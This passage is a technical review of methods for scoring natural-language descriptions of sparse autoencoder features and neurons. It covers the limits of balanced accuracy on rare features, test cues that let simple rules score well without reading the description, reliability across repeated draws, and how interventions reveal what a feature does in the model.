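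Some studies report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a random active example gets a higher rating than a random inactive one, where a tie counts as half. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC equals balanced accuracy.

### A high score with mostly wrong predictions

Balanced accuracy also doesn't depend on how rare the feature is. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens. A scorer using the feature's description flags 90% of the active tokens and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.99)/2, or 94.5%.

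In 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, 100 are active and 9,900 are not. The scorer flags 90 of the active tokens and 99 of the inactive ones, so only 90 of its 189 positive predictions, or 48%, are right. This percentage is the precision, and the 90% of active tokens that the scorer caught is the recall. If p is the share of tokens on which the feature is active, R the recall and F the share of inactive tokens wrongly flagged, then:

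$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}$$

The table compares this description with a stricter one that has the same recall but wrongly flags only 0.1% of inactive tokens. For the correlations, predictions and activations are both coded as 0 or 1.

| Wrongly flagged | Test text | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% of tokens active | 94.5% | 48% | 0.65 |
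| 0.1% | 1% of tokens active | 94.95% | 90% | 0.90 |
| 1% | half of tokens active | 94.5% | 98.9% | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | half of tokens active | 94.95% | 99.9% | 0.90 |

The stricter description is much better in ordinary text, but its balanced accuracy is less than half a point higher. Correlation shows the difference clearly when the test uses ordinary text. If half the test tokens are active, the two descriptions score almost the same on every measure.

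Many features are rarer than this. In the SAE that *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* trained for the language model Apertus-8B, about 160 of 65,536 features are active on each token, so the average feature is active on 0.24% of tokens. At that rate, the looser description would have a precision of 18%.

A small test can't measure such error rates. With 100 inactive examples, the looser description would produce one false alarm on average and the stricter one 0.1, a difference too small to notice. With 9,900 inactive tokens, the averages would be 99 and about 10.

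### Recall bias and similar inactive texts

Tests with random inactive passages favour broad descriptions. Someone could describe feature 4117 as "cooking" instead of "units of measurement in recipes". If the active passages are all recipes and the inactive ones are about football and tax law, "cooking" fits every active passage and none of the others. The description gets a perfect detection score even though most words in a recipe don't activate the feature.

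McCann calls this a recall bias and credits *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* with formalizing it. That paper reports that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and tests them on hard negatives. A hard negative for feature 4117 would be "Chop the onions and fry them until soft", which is about cooking but contains no unit. A scorer given the explanation "cooking" would wrongly predict that the feature activates on this sentence.

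Hard negatives are useful for finding where a description stops being true, but they don't measure how often it wrongly flags ordinary text. If the description "cooking" wrongly flags 80% of the sentences chosen to resemble recipes, it wouldn't necessarily flag 80% of ordinary inactive text, where such sentences are rare. Estimating how many false alarms a monitor would raise requires a large random sample of the text it will process.

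### Testing the measure itself

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, propose two sanity checks for measures of how well an explanation fits a neuron. An explanation names a property, and labels mark the inputs that have it. One check removes many of these labels, and the other adds labels to inputs without the property. A useful score should fall in both cases, but they found that many common measures hardly change.

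The looser description labels 189 of the 10,000 tokens. Removing half of these labels at random lowers balanced accuracy from 94.5% to about 72%, so balanced accuracy passes that check. But adding 189 labels at random, which doubles the total, lowers it only to 93.6%, although precision falls from 48% to 24% and correlation falls from 0.65 to about 0.46. On rare features, then, balanced accuracy is much more sensitive to missing labels than to extra ones.

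A single score can't show what is wrong with a description, so *FADE* uses four measures. Clarity measures whether text written to fit the description activates the feature more than ordinary text does. Responsiveness measures whether natural text with the described property activates the feature more than text without it. Purity measures whether the strongest activations come only from text with the property. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's value changes how much of the property appears in the model's output.

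*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* describes how to measure purity. A scorer rates natural passages 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the property, and the researcher discards the 1s as ambiguous. The researcher then ranks the rest by activation and calculates average precision. If the passages ranked 1, 2 and 4 have the property and those ranked 3 and 5 don't, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3, or 0.92.

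Comparing the measures can help identify the fault. If a feature responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, the description "Korean text" should score well on clarity but badly on purity, because passages with HTTP requests also rank highly. If a feature for words starting with S fails to activate on "short", its purity can still be perfect, because no unrelated words activate it. The failure would lower its responsiveness, but only slightly unless "short" is common in the test text.

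### Good scores for models that have learned nothing

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested whether a high score shows that a researcher has found something the model learned. It compared SAEs trained on Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on randomized versions of those models. Some versions had random weights throughout, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Others kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomized everything else. The comparison also included the models as they were before their first training step.

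In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped. Scores were near chance for a control that used the trained model but gave a token a new random vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

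The control suggests that random models do well because they still receive the same vector each time a word such as "committee" appears, so an SAE can find a feature that activates on that word. To measure how specific features were to single tokens, the study calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens. The entropy is 0 bits if all of a feature's activation is on one token and 2 bits if it is spread equally over four. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in randomized models.

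The score measures only how well a description fits a feature. "The word 'committee'" may be a completely accurate description of a feature in a random model, so these results don't show that the scores were wrong. To argue that a feature reflects something learned, a researcher needs to compare it with features from a randomized model and consider the description's content as well as its score.

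*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomized the SAE instead of the language model. One baseline fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder, so it could still learn when each feature should activate. A second fixed the encoder's directions at random values and trained only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The third, called soft-frozen, trained the decoder's directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, with only one training run per SAE. They also did about as well as fully trained SAEs when their features were used to identify properties (0.69 against 0.72) or edit specific facts (0.73 against 0.72).

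The soft-frozen baseline can still learn a good deal. Suppose w is a feature's starting direction and t is a useful direction at right angles to it, both of length one. Training can move the feature to 0.8w + 0.6t, which satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t. Two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional layer studied would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline's high scores therefore don't show that random directions are as good as learned ones. The versions with completely fixed directions are a stricter test, and their interpretability scores also stayed high.

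The same paper tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. Three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, and an accurate description of a feature doesn't strengthen that evidence.

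### How much a score depends on the test

Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE designs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* measured how much the scores depend on the SAE design and on four other choices: the corpus, the random draw of examples, the language model that wrote the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions. The table shows how much each choice contributed to the variation in scores for the small language model Pythia-160M. It excludes differences between individual features.

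| Score | Corpus | Draw of examples | Model writing the description | Wording | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

In Apertus-8B, the largest share for SAE design was 15%, for detection. The paper's main text gives slightly different percentages but also concludes that the other choices together matter more than the design. However, the study compared only three designs, and a larger difference between SAEs would have produced a larger share.

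Some of the variation from changing the corpus may be real, since a feature can behave differently in computer code and encyclopedia articles. The random draw should matter much less. Each of the five draws took ten passages at random from the 100 that activated the feature most. Feature 2208 in Pythia-160M received nearly the same description every time, and three draws produced the identical wording "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Yet its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The table compares these scores with the average scores for all the features tested in each model.

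| Draw | Feature 2208 | Average in Pythia-160M | Average in Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

The averages rise and fall almost identically in the two models. If each feature's examples had been drawn independently, random variation would mostly cancel out over the 239 features in Pythia-160M, and the averages would differ by only a few hundredths. Something must have affected all the features in a draw together. Perhaps the same random seed picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 passages. Feature 2208 mostly followed the average, apart from its high score in draw 2, so it is weaker evidence of unstable scores in individual features than it seems. It is still good evidence that simulation scores from different draws may not be comparable.

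A score's precision also depends on the number of texts tested. The simulation prompt printed in the study calls for one rating per text, not one per token. If a score came from only ten texts and the true correlation was 0.3, 95% of scores would fall between about −0.4 and 0.8 by chance alone. Detection used ten active and ten inactive passages, so its scores could change only in steps of 0.05. Feature 2208 scored 0.65 on detection in all five draws, but with steps this large, that is only modest evidence of stability.

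To measure reliability, the study used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares real differences between features with variation in repeated scores for the same feature:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if each feature's score stays the same every time it is measured, and 0.5 if repeated scores for one feature vary as much as scores vary between features. For simulation, the ICC across draws was about zero in both models. When only the wording of the description changed, it was 0.86 in Pythia-160M and 0.93 in Apertus-8B. Detection scores were also stable under rewording, but fuzzing scores were not, with ICCs of 0.24 and 0.27.

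Rankings showed a similar pattern. After rewording, about nine of the ten features with the highest detection scores in Pythia-160M stayed in the top ten. Between draws, fewer than one stayed on average, which is close to chance. The coarse steps in the scores probably contributed, since many features must have tied.

The study recommends repeating a test with several draws and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin makes a related criticism of SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. Two of its measures failed several of Chanin's checks and shouldn't be used, and others varied noticeably when only the random seed changed.

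### Scoring without reading the description

A more basic problem is that the test examples may reveal the right answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that could do well on the tests without using the description or the text. On Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, a rule that only counted the marked tokens did well.

This works because the program that prepares the tests counts tokens in two ways. In an active passage, it marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest. In each inactive passage, it marks a number of tokens equal to the average number with any activation in the active passages, rounded up. Suppose every active passage has three active tokens, with activations of 10, 2 and 1. The program marks only the token at 10, because the cut-off is 3. But it marks three tokens in every inactive passage, so anyone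 who answers "no" to passages with three marks will always be right.

Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of an SAE for GPT-2 Small. The inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and the active ones 1.9. A rule that answered "no" whenever a passage had the number of marks used for inactive passages had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that scored the same runs averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them with the program that its server uses. The reconstruction reproduced the stored order of the examples in every run.

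The rule has an unfair advantage, because Chen gave it the number of marks in the inactive passages. A rule without this information answers "no" to the passages with the most marks in each run. It scored 0.905 on the original features and 0.902 on 500 new ones, where the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs for another model, Gemma 2 2B, its lead was too uncertain to tell whether it was better.

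Other tests have similar cues. Paulo and colleagues' current software marks the same position in every inactive passage, and a rule that checks this position scores 0.978. In simulation, Neuronpedia cuts passages to 17 tokens around the peak, so 91.3% of the active passages for the GPT-2 features have their highest activation on the middle token. Always predicting activity on that token gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. In OpenAI's data for neurons, the five strongest passages come first in each file. Predicting activity on every token in those five gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, although GPT-4 wasn't given the order.

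The OpenAI example also shows that a scorer can earn a good simulation score without knowing which tokens activate the feature. With a description such as "text about cooking", it can rate recipes higher than other passages and give every word in a recipe the same rating. Chen separates this ability from the ability to choose the right tokens within a passage:

$$r = \sqrt{A\,S}\;\, r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-A)(1-S)}\;\, r_{\text{within}}$$

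The first correlation compares passage averages, and the second compares tokens after subtracting each passage's average. A is the share of the variation in activations that comes from differences between passages, and S is the same share for the scorer's ratings. If the ratings never vary within a passage, S is 1 and the second term disappears, so the score can't exceed √A. Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part separately.

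### A rule for reporting scores

Chen proposes reporting each score beside the best score that any rule in a chosen set achieves without the description. For a description e and a shuffled one ẽ, taken from another feature, a score counts as evidence about e only if:

$$\text{score}(e) > \max_g \text{score}(g) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{score}(\tilde e) \le \max_g \text{score}(g)$$

where g ranges over the rules. The shuffled description catches cues that the rules don't include. For example, a scorer might notice that marks in active passages usually fall on meaningful words, while those in inactive passages fall on words such as "of". It could then do well with any description, and the shuffled one would expose this.

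The stored fuzzing scores fail the first condition, since 0.838 is below 0.969. This doesn't prove that the scorers used the marks. Chen tested whether they had by giving inactive passages the same patterns of marks as active ones, which reduced the count rule's score to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, scored 0.861 before the change and almost exactly the same after it, so it hadn't relied on the number of marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used a different cue. It accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, but those passages may have been harder to judge.

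Chen removed the position cue from simulation by cutting 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the highest activation could fall anywhere. Always predicting the middle token now gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text, averaged 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from choosing the right tokens within passages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 with real descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so both models used the descriptions.

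### Whether published comparisons are wrong

A cue can raise every score without changing which feature or SAE scores higher. Chen tested this on 49 features that had both Neuronpedia's passages and the new ones. Jev's average was higher on Neuronpedia's passages, at 0.478, but a further experiment linked the gap to those passages' shorter length, not to their centred peak. The feature rankings from the two sets of passages had a correlation of 0.732. By a rule Chen set in advance, the test did not show that the cue had changed the ranking.

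The test might have missed a real change. When Chen added an artificial position cue to some features, the test never showed any harm, but the cue had hardly changed the ranking. Nobody yet knows how large a change must be for the test to detect it.

Chen also re-examined a published comparison of two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, in which the one with more features had the higher fuzzing score, 0.76 against 0.73. The count rule favoured the smaller SAE, so reliance on it would have narrowed the published gap. Giving both kinds of passage the same patterns of marks changed the gap by only 0.004 with Llama 3.1 70B. But Llama hadn't reproduced the published order even with the original marks. The smaller SAE scored slightly higher, by a margin that could have been chance. The published comparison therefore remains uncertain, though Chen found no evidence that the marks had reversed the order of the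 two SAEs.

### What a good score does establish

Suppose a researcher tests the description "units of measurement in instructions" for feature 4117 on new, ordinary text and gets a simulation score of 0.60. Shuffled descriptions score 0.02, and the best rule without a description scores 0.05. Over five samples of text, the score stays between 0.57 and 0.63. These results would show that the description contains information about where the feature activates in text of this kind, and that the score doesn't depend on a lucky sample or a cue in the test.

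If a scorer uses a feature's description to flag active tokens in a large random sample with 90% recall and 85% precision, anyone using the description to predict activations in similar text can expect to miss about one active token in ten. About 15 of every 100 flagged tokens will be false alarms. Those rates apply to the scorer and the description together, so a better scorer might get higher rates with the same description. These estimates also depend on the feature being about as common in the new text as in the sample.

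Comparing two descriptions of one feature is safer than interpreting a single score, provided the same scorer tests both on the same examples, because difficult passages then affect both scores. In Chen's data, descriptions by GPT-4o mini scored higher than those by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, by 0.098 on Neuronpedia's passages and by 0.062 on the new ones, though the second difference could have been chance. Cues and random inactive passages can still favour one description over another, so the comparison should include inactive passages that resemble the active ones.

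Such results would be what Lamsiyah and colleagues call moderate evidence for a description, or stronger evidence if the description also passes on similar texts where the feature is inactive and separates the feature from its neighbours, which McCann's discrimination score is designed to test. The results wouldn't show what the feature does in the model. McCann cites work by Huang and colleagues in which high-scoring explanations did not reliably predict the effects of interventions.

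Even a score that passes every control can leave most of a feature's behaviour unexplained. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in activations that a straight-line prediction from the ratings can account for. This share is 36% for a score of 0.60 and about 11% for Jev's average of 0.331, although Jev clearly used the descriptions. Some of the remainder may come from Jev's mistakes in applying accurate descriptions and some from what the descriptions leave out, but the score alone can't show how much comes from each.

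## What activates a feature and what the feature does

A description with a good score predicts when a feature activates, but it may leave out what the feature does. If feature 4117 activates on units of measurement, such as "cup" in "a cup of flour" or "pinch" in "a pinch of salt", it might help the model keep track of quantities. Or it might only make "of" more likely as the next token, since "of" often follows a unit of measurement in English. The activating examples would look the same in both cases.

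Feature 4117 activates on units of measurement, but a researcher needs all four premises in the table to conclude that it represents units of measurement for the model.

| Premise | How it could be false | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature activates on units of measurement in general and on little else | The examples came only from recipes | New text, including near misses |
| The pattern comes from the model's own computation | Recipes have a regular structure that almost any network would preserve | Comparison with a random model and with what later layers read |
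| Later layers use the feature | Nothing in the output depends on it | Changing its value while the model runs |
| They use it for something connected with units | It only makes "of" likelier | Reading what the feature adds, and checking which outputs change |

Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores test only the premise about where the feature activates. Most of the evidence for the other premises comes from how the feature's activation changes the model's later computation and output.

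### The vector a feature adds

An MLP neuron has a fixed output vector (its list of output weights), and the input determines how much of that vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) credits the underlying idea to Geva and colleagues, who viewed a layer's output as a collection of updates from single neurons, many of which encode a recognisable concept. An SAE feature has a similar vector, its decoder direction.

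This vector can be read as words. At its last step, a language model compares its state with a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product is the token's score, and a higher score makes the token more probable. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, apply the same comparison to a neuron's weights. If w is the output vector, U holds the token vectors and a is the activation, then

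$$z = wU, \qquad \text{change in the score of token } t = a\,z_t$$

The neuron most promotes the tokens with the highest entries in z and most suppresses those with the lowest. The table shows an example calculation for an imaginary neuron with w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.1) and an activation of 8.

| Token | Token vector | Entry in z | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| of | (1, 0, 1) | 0.3 | +2.4 |
| and | (0, 1, 0) | −0.1 | −0.8 |
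| spoon | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.2 | −1.6 |

The score for "of" rises by 3.2 relative to "and", which multiplies the odds for "of" over "and" by e^3.2, or about 25. At an activation of −8, every change would have the opposite sign, and the neuron would suppress "of".

The calculation is nearly exact for a neuron in the last layer, apart from a final rescaling step. In earlier layers, it leaves out everything that later layers do with the vector. Researchers have developed many alternatives, known as lenses. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into output that people can partly interpret, usually a distribution over tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each number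 in a later state changes when each number in an earlier state changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text to give one estimate per layer of what a vector added there will turn into.

An average can hide effects that differ between contexts. If a vector raises the score of "of" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero. Very noisy rates from some positions also corrupt the average, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings.

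### Changing a feature while the model runs

Researchers can predict a feature's effect from its vector, then test the prediction by intervening on the feature. They can set the feature to zero (ablation), add a multiple of its vector to the model's state (steering), or give the feature the value it has on another input (patching).

An SAE feature needs extra care because the SAE reconstructs the model's state imperfectly. Let h be the state, z the SAE's feature activations, D the matrix of decoder directions and b the constant vector. The reconstruction is b + Dz, and the error is e = h − (b + Dz). To change the activations from z to z′ without losing the error, Lamsiyah and colleagues give this edit:

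$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z)$$

Suppose the state is (3, 1), the reconstruction is (2.8, 0.7), and later layers use only the second number. A researcher removes a feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 2. The edit above gives (1, 1), so the second number stays at 1 and the output doesn't change. If the researcher instead puts the edited reconstruction into the model, the state becomes (0.8, 0.7). The output then changes because the second number has dropped by 30%. The researcher may wrongly attribute the output change to the feature.

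### GPT-4's descriptions on both sides

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reported the first systematic test of whether explanations capture both what activates a neuron and what the neuron does. The paper examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, using a sample of 300 descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%.

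GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each one into a sentence. Huang and colleagues then checked whether the described neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether the description fitted it. On average, neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions fitted 50% of the text that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" activated in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. Another, for four-digit years, activated on 1959 but not on 2003.

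These neurons had high simulation scores because each score used only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as activating on "2000 and 2001". If 0.1% of passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random passages contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the test will almost always miss the error in the description.

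Huang and colleagues counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. This may penalize a description too heavily for what it leaves out, since Tigges and colleagues later found that strong activations account for most of a neuron's influence. But a higher cutoff couldn't have improved the result for phrases that fit the description, because the neuron was already inactive on 36% of them and raising the cutoff can't lower that share.

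They also trained a simple classifier on the activations of several neurons to predict whether text fitted a description. The table compares randomly picked neurons with neurons whose descriptions matched. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages above.

| Neurons used | F1, matching descriptions | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a classifier | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
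| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, the descriptions hardly mattered. Information about a concept is spread so widely through a layer that a classifier can find it almost anywhere. This is a reason not to conclude much from finding it in a feature's activation.

Huang and colleagues used patching to test how neurons affect the model's output. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. They replaced a neuron's activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should become 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations, including converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. In each test, they patched the top few per cent of neurons in a layer, then progressively more, and compared three ways of ranking the neurons.

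Neurons ranked by GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where they did somewhat better. A third ranking did far better than both. It favoured neurons whose activations were high on words for the concept and low on other words in the test sentences. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

The result therefore counts more against GPT-4's descriptions than against activation patterns in general. Activations recorded on the task's own sentences were a good guide to which neurons mattered, but GPT-4's summaries of activations on other text weren't. The 20% still amounted to hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's answer.

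Some of the trouble came from ambiguous wording. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. The answer determines whether a neuron's inactivity on question marks contradicts the description or confirms it. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", which is just as hard to test.

### Descriptions built from the output

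If people want to use a description to change a model's behaviour, it makes sense to base it on the feature's effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) compares the usual method, which uses the examples that activate a feature most strongly, with two methods that use the feature's effect on the model's output. One reads the feature's vector as tokens, as in the calculation above. The other raises the feature's value while the model runs and records which tokens become more likely. Neither of these two requires running a large corpus through the model to find examples.

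They tested how well each description predicted what activates the feature and how well it predicted what the feature does to the output. Combinations of the three methods did best on both tests, as one would expect if the two kinds of evidence cover different facts. For feature 4117, the examples would supply "units of measurement" and the vector would supply "of", and neither could be worked out reliably from the other.

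Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones. Combining the two sometimes gave a meaning that neither had alone. For example, "activates on units of measurement" and "promotes 'of'" combine into "expects a quantity to be followed by its substance".

Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE, a method that looks for a neuron's meanings in its weights. It searches near the neuron's weight vector for directions that affect a few tokens strongly and the rest barely at all. It measures this with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the tokens' standardised scores. With 100 tokens, a vector that raises one token and leaves the others unchanged has a kurtosis of 98, while a vector that raises half of them and lowers the other half equally has a kurtosis of 1. After finding a direction, ROTATE hides the tokens it affects most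 and searches again, which gives a list of directions for each neuron.

In direct comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, descriptions compiled from these directions won two to three times as often as optimised descriptions based on activating text. They also beat a baseline that combined activating text with the tokens the neuron promotes. Avrahamy and colleagues found the directions without running any text through the model, but the language model that described each direction also saw examples that strongly activated it, so the comparison doesn't show that weights can replace examples. The benefit may come largely from describing a neuron's meanings one at a time.

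### One "John" for a password cracker and a Gospel

What activates a feature can differ from what the feature does, as an example from Shone and Dunlap shows. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron adds the token "John". A reader who saw only the two prompts would probably call the neuron polysemantic, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

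The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. Someone who read the vector as tokens without checking the activation's sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

Shone and Dunlap set out to answer three objections to studying neurons: that a neuron often activates on unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, then tested these readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

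They answer the objection about unrelated inputs by reporting that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. This is compatible with the long record of neurons that respond to a mixture of texts, because many different inputs can activate a neuron, but the neuron can only add or subtract its one output vector.

The 1% is a share of cases, not neurons, and it depends on what the lens can detect. If part of an output vector has an effect that no token expresses, such as shifting attention to an earlier sentence, a description in tokens would probably miss it and make the neuron look simpler than it is. The figure also depends on what counts as one concept. Here, "John" is one name for two unrelated things. If the neuron's function is to supply the name, "adds 'John'" fully describes its output. A later layer that depends on which John the text is about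 must get that information from somewhere else.

Shone and Dunlap tested whether representations change between layers by moving neurons' outputs from one layer to another. If each layer used its own coordinates, a vector that meant "John" in one layer would mean something else in another. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

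Shone and Dunlap selected neurons for practical use by both what activates them and what they add. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search by keyword or similarity, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods. A description of "John" from the output side would be little help for detection, though, because readers couldn't tell from it which of the many texts about people called John will activate the neuron.

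### Why the activations don't determine the effect

Researchers often choose which SAE features to intervene on by ranking them by how closely their activations follow some behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that in general no such ranking can determine what an intervention will do.

Activations and outputs alone may not show which feature a model's output depends on, so finding out can require an intervention. Suppose features p and q always have the same activation, and one model outputs 2p while another outputs 2q. The two models have identical activations and outputs on every input, so every statistic calculated from them is identical too. Yet removing p reduces the first model's output to zero and has no effect on the second.

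Guo and colleagues' proof covers any intervention that moves the model's state in a direction in which the recorded states never differ. Interventions in their experiments usually did this, because they compared prompts in groups of at most 11. Eleven points can differ in at most 10 independent directions, while the model's state has thousands. A larger collection of prompts would cover more directions, so the small groups partly explain why nearly all of a typical edit lay outside the observed directions.

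The model's weights supply the missing information. A researcher can calculate the gradient ∇F, which gives the rate at which the output F changes with each number in the state H. The estimated effect of an edit Δ, averaged over prompts, is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\,\big]$$

For the model whose output is 2q, the gradient with respect to p is zero, so the formula correctly predicts that removing p will change nothing. The calculation takes one backward pass through the model per prompt.

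Guo and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. An activation-based method selected 39 features for this task. Removing its top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, although the edit was four times as large as for the feature ranked 23rd. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been making "Turkish" less likely. They picked this case afterwards as an illustration, and their evidence for a general problem comes from testing four combinations of model and SAE on 11 tasks.

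There, they compared the gradient estimate with a linear probe, which predicts the effect from how the output varies with the feature's activation across prompts. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35%. The probe did worse than guessing, probably in part because it read only the last token. Such a probe predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens. The probe also overestimated effect sizes, typically by a factor of tens to hundreds.

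Guo and colleagues trace the difference to three sources. The output may respond nonlinearly to the feature, so the slope across prompts differs from the slope at any one of them. The feature's activation may correlate with other things that affect the output but the edit doesn't change. The size of the edit may also vary with the model's sensitivity, for instance if a feature is active mainly on prompts where the output is easy to change.

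This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that activations were a good guide to the neurons that matter. They patched large groups of neurons, and a large group can include the important ones even if activations rank them in the wrong order. Guo and colleagues tested features individually and in small sets, where the order matters much more.

### Structure that comes from the data

A deeper objection is that a pattern in the activations may reflect the data and not anything the model does with it. For example, a network might take points on a complicated curve in a plane and do nothing but rotate the plane. An SAE trained on the rotated points might learn a feature for each bend in the curve, because the bends allow a sparse description. Descriptions of these features could predict their activations perfectly, even though the network applies the same rotation to every point, regardless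 of the bends.

Even when the model uses the information, the activations may not show in what form. Suppose a model handles images of red or blue squares and circles. An SAE could learn four separate features ("red", "blue", "square" and "circle"), with two active on each image, or four combinations, such as "red square", with one active on each image. The sparsity penalty is lower for the combinations. If each image instead contained three colours and three shapes in every combination, the separate features would need 3 + 3 = 6 activations and the combinations 3 × 3 = 9, so the penalty would be lower for the separate features. Which form the SAE learns therefore depends on how many properties occur together in the data, and the model's later layers may use the other form.

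Researchers can check whether a feature matters by steering or removing it. This would show where the effect isn't proportional to the feature's strength, at least if they knew what effect to expect. But it can't easily distinguish a feature the model uses from another that points in nearly the same direction, because changing either one changes the model's state in much the same way.

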